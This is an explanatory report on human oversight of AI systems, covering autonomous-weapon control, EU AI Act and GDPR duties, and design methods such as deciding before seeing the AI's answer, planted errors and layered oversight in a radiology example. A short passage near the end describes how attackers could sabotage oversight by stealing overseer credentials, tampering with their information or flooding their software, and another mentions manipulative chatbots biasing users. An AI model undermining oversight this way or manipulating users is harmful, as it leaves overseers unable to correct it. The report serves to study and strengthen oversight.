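This was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because the car hadn't learned behaviour that no one could have foreseen. People cross roads outside crosswalks every day, and engineers chose the one-second delay. The system failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond properly to a person in its path. It may also have failed the tracing condition, in the same way as the weapon whose programmers and commander each relied on the other. The engineers relied on the operator to stay attentive and make up for the software's limits,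 but an operator who had watched the car drive itself for hours could easily come to rely on the software.

It is harder to say whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone. She had causal power, because she could brake or steer at any time. She also had epistemic access if she looked up, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her self-control is more doubtful, because long, uneventful watching wears down almost anyone's attention, but it didn't force her to pick up a phone. She deserved some of the blame. Elish's idea still fits the legal outcome, because the criminal courts punished only her, while the people who had designed her job and removed her colleague faced no charges.

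### Control with nobody able to step in

Vasquez could have stopped the car, but on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system might be under meaningful human control even if nobody could stop it. For example, a weapon might respond to everything its commander has reason to care about, and she might understand it thoroughly and accept that she must answer for what it does. The weapon would seem to meet both conditions, even if nobody could call it back after she launched it.

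Critics such as Peter Asaro would say that she has given up control. They think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda disagrees. He argues that a commander who follows NATO's procedures for choosing targets makes the important decisions before the launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with Roorda. They think a person can control an attack without being close to it in time or space, but they doubt that current procedures give commanders enough understanding of the weapons.

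One reply to the objection is that tracking requires more than it seems to. Suppose the commander learns an hour after the launch that families have taken shelter in the target building. Her reasons have changed, and the weapon still tracks them only if it can detect the families and turn back by itself, or turn back on her order. For a long mission in a changing place, tracking will therefore usually require a way to intervene, or strict limits on where and for how long the weapon operates. An airbag doesn't need a way to intervene, because nobody's reasons change in the fraction of a second it takes to inflate.

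Even if a weapon could detect every such change by itself, it would be difficult to know that it could. The software that sorted wolves from huskies looked reliable until someone worked out that it was detecting snow. A person who can step in provides some protection against a mistake that no test has revealed, but an overseer can also add more errors than she removes, as the 10,000 head scans showed.

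Even perfect proof wouldn't fully answer the objection. If nobody could stop a machine that always did the right thing, people would still depend on it as much as Pettit's slave depends on his kind master. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that they offer tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions, so others can add a power to intervene. The hospital has good reason to add it. A manager who understands the head-scan tool and accepts responsibility for it gives the patient's family someone to hold to account, but only a person with the power and time to change the report can help the patient before the report reaches the ward.

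## What human oversight does the law require, and does it work?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. For example, a hospital that uses a head-scan tool will eventually have a legal duty to give its radiologist the means to overrule the tool. An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts important decisions in which no human takes part. A company can avoid the GDPR's restriction by involving a person in the decision, but that doesn't excuse it from its other duties under the AI Act.

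### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

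1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. The radiologist might need to know that the tool performs badly on blurred scans.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean an 80% chance of a bleed, or only that the scan looks more suspicious than most.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversing matters when a tool has already acted, for instance by moving a scan down the queue.
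5. Intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state. If the radiologist switches the tool off, the scans it was sorting should still reach her.

An engineer can check the last two by pressing the buttons. The second is harder to check and may not protect anyone. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one, although the researchers had warned them about the bias. A provider could arguably satisfy the second requirement's wording with a notice on the screen. Article 14's demand for *effective* oversight may require more, but the article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch.

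Under Article 14, oversight is also meant to protect against risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. A provider therefore can't sell an inaccurate tool and count on the radiologist to correct its errors.

### What the hospital must do

The provider decides which safeguards to build into the system and which to leave to the deployer, in this case the hospital. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the tool endangers patients even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue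 delay. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at work. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is generally €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither article mentions how much time an overseer needs. Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, so a manager who allows 30 seconds per scan could point out that the radiologist is competent, trained and authorised to stop any report. A regulator could answer that she lacks "the necessary support". The provider could settle this by setting a minimum reading time in its instructions, but a long minimum, such as four minutes, would make the tool harder to sell.

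A company can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also state that a company that markets a general-purpose chatbot for almost any use can't keep it out of the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and the Act exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks.

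### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium uses such a system to look for banned fans, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If the two judge independently, both will confirm only 4% of the false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, the figure stays at 20%. But independent review also rejects more true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, the pair will confirm only 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

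The rule has a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes could get someone detained. It doesn't apply to them where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 provides a weaker safeguard by forbidding decisions that have an adverse legal effect and are based solely on the system's output. A single officer's check might be enough to satisfy that.

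### Why the rules don't apply yet

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, a few days before the first were due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moves the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, including those for hiring, education and credit. The duties will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, to systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices, which would normally include the head-scan tool. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance.

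If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The requirement to train the people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

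The European Commission still has to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued guidance. Much will depend on the harmonised standards, which translate the legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised is legally presumed to have complied.

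The German standards body, DIN, released a draft standard on human oversight on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has sections on testing for automation bias, how quickly overseers must react, overloaded overseers, and situations where nobody could intervene in time. Article 14 covers most of this only in general terms, if at all. But according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, so it may be less helpful to a hospital working out how many radiologists it needs.

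### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

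The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole, since a lender could have software score applicants and a clerk press "refuse". European data protection authorities said in their guidelines that companies can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way to avoid Article 22. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it, because the bank had made the decision.

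The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the agency that calculated it.

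Under the ruling, a person's influence on the result matters more than her presence. To show that it doesn't draw strongly on scores, a bank needs someone who looks at more than the score and can reach a different result. The same reasoning would probably apply to a company that scores job applicants for an employer who interviews only the highest scorers. But the court didn't explain what counts as drawing strongly. If a bank refuses 95 of every 100 people with low scores, its staff may be following the score blindly, or they may have studied each application and usually agreed with the score.

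### Britain and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and a minister can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count. The Act allows most solely automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. British companies therefore have less reason than European ones to pretend that a person was involved, but they can also make more decisions without one.

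Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a more demanding standard. In its report of 14 September 2026, discussed in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee says reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. It rejects the idea that a person's mere presence is enough. Taken literally, this standard would require many reviewers to study a case before seeing the system's answer, as in the arrangement where the radiologist reads first. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on their judgment and the practical power to do so in time. The committee also recommended an AI bill and an independent oversight body, but its recommendations aren't law.

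California's privacy regulations define human involvement more concretely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets these conditions, the system falls outside the rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. In September 2026 the state also limited dismissals decided by AI alone, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in 2025. Such a limit does little for a worker if her manager can comply by approving whatever the software recommends.

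### The case against relying on a reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does. Others emphasised officials' discretion or required a person's input to be meaningful. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk AI. Washington State allowed agencies to use facial recognition for important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

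Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do any of the jobs these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make bad systems look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a tool that often misjudges claims. The public might reject a tool that cuts benefits by itself, but if a caseworker signs each decision, the agency can describe the tool as advice. The signature doesn't make the tool more accurate, and when a family wrongly loses its benefits, the agency and the company that sold the tool can blame the caseworker.

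He doesn't want to ban government algorithms or let them decide alone. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency has to pass two stages before it can use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions:

1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. If the tool violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or isn't trustworthy, the agency may not use it even with a human reviewer. The agency must also have evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions.
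2. It publishes this justification and can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

The welfare agency would probably fail at the first stage, which would require it to compare its caseworkers' decisions with and without the tool before the results affected any real claimant.

Green's second objection applies better to the GDPR than to the AI Act, because involving a human reviewer can exempt a decision from the GDPR's rule but not from the AI Act's. The AI Act also has something like his first stage. Before using many high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how humans will oversee the system. But they don't have to prove that the oversight works or ask the public to approve it.

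His claim that people can't do the job is too broad. Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. But these successes support his demand for evidence in each case, since nobody could have predicted them just from knowing that a person was reviewing the AI's output.

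His alternative also has drawbacks. A small town may not be able to afford a proper trial, and voters may approve a tool that mistreats an unpopular minority. An agency would have to prove that a new algorithm is better than its officials, who could carry on without proving anything. If the officials are worse than the algorithm, the delay will harm people too. Public approval makes sense for a welfare office but would be hard to apply to a private employer's hiring software.

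### More than one pair of eyes

Part of this dispute is about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction. Gaube and colleagues use it for an arrangement that includes audits and the power to withdraw a system. On their definition, institutional oversight is another layer of human oversight, and the layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. An auditor can find a bias that a caseworker would miss, and the caseworker can help a claimant who can't wait for the audit. The arrangement fails if every layer relies on the one before it, for example if the auditor checks only that the caseworker signed.

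In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux expects overseers to fail at times because they lack competence or have bad incentives. He borrows principles that democracies use to protect themselves from fallible officials, such as giving reasons, limiting terms of office, deciding in groups and allowing legal challenges. A hospital that followed them might appoint its overseers for a year at a time, require reasons for accepting a doubtful result as well as for rejecting one, and have a panel decide whether to keep an AI tool. The main advantage of these measures over a warning about automation bias is that they don't require radiologists to be extraordinarily attentive. The panel's decision could still be badly informed if its members are.

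Laux also separates oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards. A court sentence isn't valid without a judge, so the judge's role matters even if she never catches an error. An employee who reviews refused insurance claims is there to correct mistakes, so if she never finds any, her employer should investigate why.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the AI Act focuses too much on one person and one machine. In her view, expertise depends on the relationships professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people their decisions affect. A radiologist who used to ask a colleague about a doubtful scan may stop asking when a tool gives her a confident score. Developers who never visit the ward may not learn which warnings are wrong so often that she ignores them.

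Banks argues from sociology and doesn't test whether closer relationships help people catch more of an AI system's errors. Her advice seems to conflict with the rule that two people must verify a face match separately, because colleagues who talk can persuade each other of the same mistake. But they could keep their answers independent and still learn from each other if they each recorded an answer before discussing any disagreements.

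### How a regulator could check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. With a checklist, an inspector can check whether a radiologist had training and a working override button, but not whether she catches the AI's mistakes.

Better records would help. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted site Futurium, asks whether an organisation could reconstruct a decision six months later. The organisation would need to know what the clinician saw, which version of the model she used and what score it gave. A regulator would also want to know how long she spent on each case and whether her employer penalised people for overriding the tool or working slowly.

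The rate at which reviewers override a system can mislead as a measure of oversight, because it counts correct and mistaken overrides alike. Suppose a tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and two reviewers each override 50 decisions, a rate of 5%. The first reviewer corrects 40 errors and changes 10 correct decisions to wrong ones, which reduces the total from 50 errors to 20. The second overrides almost at random, correcting 2 errors and changing 48 correct decisions to wrong ones, which raises the total to 96.

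To tell them apart, the regulator needs many cases in which someone has independently established the right answer. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, 1,000 cases will contain about 10 errors. A reviewer who catches 6 of those 10 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. Measuring that rate to within about 10 percentage points would take around 100 errors, or 10,000 ordinary cases. A radiologist who reads 106 scans a shift would need about 94 shifts to read that many.

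A quicker method would be to plant errors in past cases and mix them into the reviewer's normal work. The hospital would have to keep these cases from affecting the care of real patients, and the errors would have to be rare and hard to spot, or she would become more alert than usual. The regulator should also compare the tool alone, the reviewer alone and the two together, and count the harm from each kind of mistake.

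Another experiment could help a court decide whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score. The regulator could give similar loan officers the same application, with a high score in some copies and a low score in others. If nearly all the officers lend when the score is high and refuse when it is low, the score in effect determines the decision, however carefully they fill in the form. A good score is evidence, so some influence is legitimate, and lawmakers or judges would still have to decide how much is too much.

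None of these tests covers what happens to a person after a wrong decision. Crick therefore treats the chance to contest a decision as a separate test, alongside whether people can control the system and whether they have the authority to act. A regulator could sample refused applicants and find out how many knew that AI was involved, how many received reasons they could answer, and how many of those with a good case got the decision changed. It would need to repeat all these measurements after a major system update, because a reviewer who knew the old version's mistakes may not recognise the new one's.

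## Which design methods help people stay in control?

A radiologist may have a button that overrules the head-scan tool and still be unlikely to press it when she should. She may trust the tool too much, she may have lost the attention or skill to notice its mistakes, or she may notice a mistake but lack the time or authority to act on it. Designers have methods for all three problems, but most of the experiments concern excessive trust.

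### Deciding before seeing the answer

If a radiologist sees an AI tool's answer first, she may look for reasons to agree with it. The software can prevent this by hiding the answer until she has recorded her own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts people so they think before accepting a suggestion. Other versions make people wait for the advice, ask for it, or answer questions about it.

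In an influential early test, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

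When the AI was wrong, 64% of the people who saw its suggestion straight away followed it, compared with 48% of those in the forcing groups. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. But people who had no AI at all got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Across all questions, forcing made little difference to accuracy (57%, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion straight away), which suggests that it also made people slightly less likely to follow good advice. The three versions of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

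Asking people to give reasons had a clearer benefit in a newer experiment. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) compared two groups of students, 129 in all, who had each written a short proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, an older model. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, including one that recommended an irrelevant source of data. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41%. The second group accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the first. Writing reasons therefore seems to have helped students tell good suggestions from bad ones, rather than just making them more suspicious.

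Even so, they accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their justifications were superficial. They had also just written the proposals, so they were well placed to judge whether a suggestion fitted. A clerk who reviews a stranger's loan application knows much less about the case.

Other tests have been less encouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who had to identify the assumptions behind each plan overlooked fewer errors than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps. But they didn't do clearly better than people who answered no questions, and one adjusted analysis linked the assumption questions to less accurate reviews. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots,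 cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three cognitive forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding before seeing the tool's advice adds time to every case, including the many that the tool gets right. It can also make people stubborn, which may be why clinicians rejected so much good advice in some of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. A hospital that asks for the radiologist's opinion first therefore needs a good way to settle disagreements between the radiologist and the tool.

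### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score can help an overseer decide which cases to check. In the earlier example, the tool labelled 10,000 scans "no bleed", and 100 of those labels were wrong. A radiologist who checked every scan increased the total to 535 errors. Suppose the tool marks 500 of the scans as uncertain, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. If she checks only those 500, still catching 60% of wrong labels and changing 5% of right ones, she corrects 36 errors and adds 22, which leaves 86 in total.

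If the confidence score doesn't predict errors, the same policy makes the results worse. The 500 scans would then contain only about 5 errors. She would correct 3 of them but add about 25 of her own, bringing the total to about 122 errors. Even with a good score, nobody rechecks the 40 scans that the tool got wrong with high confidence.

In *To Trust or to Think*, people who saw how confident the AI was did no better than people who saw only an explanation. Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues benefited from a traffic-light signal, but the researchers had based it on three other language models. A second system may detect an error that the first made with high confidence, unless both make the same mistake.

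Explanations are supposed to let people check an AI's reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. A busy person may assume an AI is competent because it gives an explanation, without examining the explanation itself. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. It also describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

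In a maze, checking whether a highlighted route hits a wall is much quicker than finding a route yourself. Similarly, if a tool wrongly highlights a calcification on a head scan as blood, the radiologist can look at the spot and reject the finding. But if the tool reports no bleed, it has nothing to highlight, and she can check the result only by reading the whole scan. Explanations of this kind should therefore help her more with false alarms than with missed bleeds, which are usually more dangerous.

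### Feedback and practice

People might use explanations better if they later learned whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked again at the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and never learned the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies included outcome feedback, where researchers told participants the correct answer after each case.

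When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI did worse together than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and tasks with quick answers may differ in other ways from tasks without them. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

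Useful feedback is harder to arrange in a hospital than in an experiment. Surgery or a second scan may confirm a bleed within days. But a patient with a missed bleed may go home, get worse and turn up at another hospital, and the radiologist may never hear about it. If she learns only what happened to patients with suspected bleeds, she will find out about her false alarms but not her misses. The hospital can correct this by having a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans that she and the tool both cleared, although this takes another expert's time.

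Practice with an AI doesn't always teach people to manage without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first, some looked at the evidence first, and others practised checking sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI answers. Those who had started with the evidence did no better than those who had started with the AI's answer, and may have done slightly worse. However, ten claims is very little practice, and the AI was always right, so nobody could learn to catch its mistakes.

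Short spells of manual work may help people stay alert. In a 1996 flight-simulator experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had volunteers watch an automated engine monitor while doing other tasks. The volunteers missed many of the automation's failures. Some of them then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, they detected more failures than volunteers whose automation had never stopped. A hospital could similarly hide its AI tool's findings from a radiologist for an hour. Keeping the tool running would preserve the second opinion for patients, and another radiologist could resolve any disagreement before the report went out.

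### Planted errors and rotation

Real threats are rare in airport screening, so software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was a test. A hospital could use planted errors in the same way, and a regulator might use the same errors to measure oversight.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. But they found that rarity mainly affects how willing people are to report a target, not how well they can see one. Planting errors may therefore make a radiologist report more real bleeds but also raise more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if misses do much more harm than false alarms.

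Rotating people between tasks is a simpler way to keep them attentive. EU rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes without it. At that rate, an airport needs three screeners for every two machines, although the screeners can do other work between sessions. A radiologist who reads each scan herself probably needs less rotation than someone who waits for alarms.

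### Oversight as a job

An overseer also has to want to keep checking. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which 12 people who had marked student work supervised an AI system that graded tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, about 15 seconds each.

Most of the graders started by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found that they couldn't finish, and felt frustrated, useless or bored. Some then concentrated on unusual answers or on students the AI might have failed unfairly. One grader who looked for undeserved points felt bad about only lowering students' marks. Another enjoyed the work more when trying to save students from being failed by mistake.

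The participants wanted a clear role, information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other people. Some groups removed the "accept" button for individual answers from the interfaces they designed on paper, because it encouraged them to grade everything again. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with SMART, a theory that good work is stimulating, builds mastery, allows autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. They produced a list of twelve things for designers to consider, such as whether overseers use a variety of skills, can choose how to check the AI, and can see what their corrections achieve.

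Nobody tested whether the new designs helped people catch more errors, and the people who use a design aren't always good judges of that. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants found the less effective set of questions more helpful. One workshop group wanted the AI to appear as a penguin that danced when a student wrote a good answer. This might make grading more pleasant, but it could also make graders more willing to agree with the AI.

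Some of the groups' ideas also don't transfer to medicine. A grader can reasonably check only a sample of tests, but a radiologist who must sign every report can't leave most of them unread.

### Time and the power to act

The students and online volunteers in these experiments had no manager setting targets for them. At work, an overseer with targets to meet may spot an error and still let it pass.

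The effect of a time shortage depends partly on what the system does by default. If the tool reads first and its drafts go out after ten minutes whether or not the radiologist has read them, some reports will go out unread when time is short, and nobody will notice. The hospital could instead hold each report until the radiologist opens it. A shortage of time would then create a growing queue, which managers can see and respond to by calling in help. Patients would sometimes wait longer, so the hospital would need a limit on the queue and a colleague on call.

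The power to stop a system needs similar preparation. In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a defect can pull a cord to summon help, and the line stops if the team can't fix the problem in time. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs both permission to intervene and a feasible way to do so in the circumstances. A radiologist may have permission to switch off the head-scan tool, but she won't do it at two in the morning if that leaves her with 240 unsorted scans. The hospital should decide in advance who will sort the scans when the tool is off, and rehearse the switch to manual work.

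People who disagree with an AI system need protection from extra scrutiny as well as from being fired. In the Nevada plan for unemployment claims, only referees who disagreed with the AI would have faced an investigation. The department could remove much of this imbalance by also investigating a random sample of agreements. It would have to read more files, but it would also find errors that the AI and the referee had both missed.

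People affected by a decision also need a way to correct it, because they often know things that the overseer doesn't. In the 2010s, Michigan's unemployment agency used software (not a modern AI system) that wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency sent many of its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking, so they missed the deadline to reply. A workable appeal therefore starts with a notice that reaches the person, gives reasons they can answer, and names someone who can change the result. An agency can also postpone the penalty until it has heard the person's side, if the delay would do little harm to others.

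### Three layers of oversight

Even a radiologist with plenty of time and authority can't see patterns that appear only over thousands of scans. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, each with different people, information and powers. For the head-scan tool, their plan looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
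| **Real-time** | The radiologists who write the reports | The tool's marks and scores, the images, and disagreements between them | Override or ignore the tool, get a second opinion, alert the ward |
| **Systemic** | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Changes in alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing times | Retrain or redesign the tool, restrict its use or suspend it |
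| **Compliance** | Compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies | Audits, reports of harm, negligence claims | Order changes, impose sanctions or withdraw certification |

Overseers in each layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, intervening and checking the result. They also pass problems to one another. If a radiologist notices that the tool often fails on blurred scans, she can correct the report in front of her and alert the safety team, which can restrict the tool's use on such scans.

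Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting such a plan. A hospital starts by describing the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, it then writes down the purpose, the technology, the staff and their authority, and the rules and constraints they work under. Finally, it describes the four steps of the cycle, including how often people monitor the system and what they record.

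A completed template can reveal gaps, for example if the person who receives error reports has no power to suspend the tool. But it can leave a serious problem vague. The radiology example lists the constraints on real-time oversight as "time pressure, interruptions, and high workload", but doesn't say how long a radiologist has for each scan. A hospital could give the same answer whether she had four minutes or 30 seconds. Small teams of the paper's authors filled in the template for four uses of AI. This shows that people can complete it, but not that it reduces harm.

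Overseers and their equipment also need protection. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, warn that someone who wants to sabotage an AI system may attack its oversight instead. An attacker could steal an overseer's password, bribe or threaten her, tamper with her information or flood her software with requests until it stops working. Possible defenses include intrusion detection, rehearsed attacks and logs that neither the overseer nor the AI system can alter.

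### Starting with the people affected

Someone still has to decide what all this oversight is meant to protect. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a way to make that decision part of the design process. A hospital could apply it in three steps:

1. **Identify the people affected.** Radiologists use the head-scan tool directly. It also affects patients, relatives, ward staff and people waiting for other kinds of scan, although most of them never see it. The hospital asks members of each group what they care about and what they fear.
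2. **Turn their values into requirements.** Patients may value being able to choose. This leads to a norm, that refusing the tool shouldn't cost anyone safe care, and then to a requirement that engineers and managers can check, such as a reading by a radiologist within an hour for anyone with a suspected bleed.
3. **Test the result with the people concerned.** The hospital measures how long patients who refuse actually wait, and asks whether they understood the choice. If the design fails, the team goes back and changes it.

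The second step is the most useful because a time limit is much easier to test than a value like "autonomy". It can also expose conflicts. The safety team wants detailed records of every decision, while radiologists may fear that managers will use the records to rank them. The hospital might keep the records but withhold individual scores from managers.

The procedure doesn't determine who should win when no compromise is possible, or stop a hospital from consulting only people who are likely to agree. It also takes months of staff time.

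### A better workflow for the radiologist

Suppose the hospital chooses the arrangement in which the radiologist reads first, and improves it with some of these methods:

1. The tool may move a suspicious scan up the queue, but the radiologist doesn't see why. She reads the scan with the patient's history and records "bleed", "no bleed" or "unsure".
2. The software then shows the tool's result, with any suspicious region marked. If they agree, she signs the report.
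3. If they disagree, she looks again and writes a sentence explaining her decision. She can report a bleed that the tool missed on her own authority. If she wants to dismiss a bleed that the tool reported, a second radiologist reads the scan first, without seeing either answer.
4. Twice a shift, the software plants an old scan with a wrong result from the tool. It tells her afterwards that this was a test and deletes her report.
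5. She spends 20 minutes of each shift reviewing confirmed diagnoses from earlier cases, including some from the random sample of cleared scans.
6. No report goes out unread. She can hide the tool's results whenever they seem unreliable, and the senior radiologist on call can suspend it for everyone.

The radiologist doesn't need separate practice without AI, because she forms her own opinion of every scan. But the new steps take up to 50 minutes of her eight-hour shift: up to 18 for the two planted scans, 12 for writing a sentence about each of roughly a dozen disagreements, and 20 for reviewing past cases. In the remaining 430 minutes, at four and a half minutes per scan, she can read about 95 scans instead of 106. The hospital also has to pay for the second radiologist.

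To find out whether this is worth it, the hospital could choose at random which weeks use the new workflow and which use the old one. A simple comparison of before and after would have the same weakness as the colonoscopy studies. It would need several measures:

| Aim | Measure | Sign of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Less harm** | Confirmed missed bleeds and false alarms, weighted by the harm they do | Less harm than under the old workflow and, in tests on past scans, less than the tool or the radiologists alone |
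| **Better checking** | Share of the tool's errors that radiologists correct, and share of its correct results that they overrule | More corrections without more mistaken overrides |
| **Lasting skill** | Accuracy of radiologists' first readings | No decline over a year or more |
| **Safe waiting times** | Time from scan to report, including for patients who refuse the tool | Nobody waits longer than is medically safe |
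| **Real authority** | How quickly staff suspend the tool in drills, and whether overrides affect their evaluations | Fast suspensions and no penalties |
| **Working appeals** | Share of patients with a wrong report who learn of it and get it corrected | A larger share, reached sooner |

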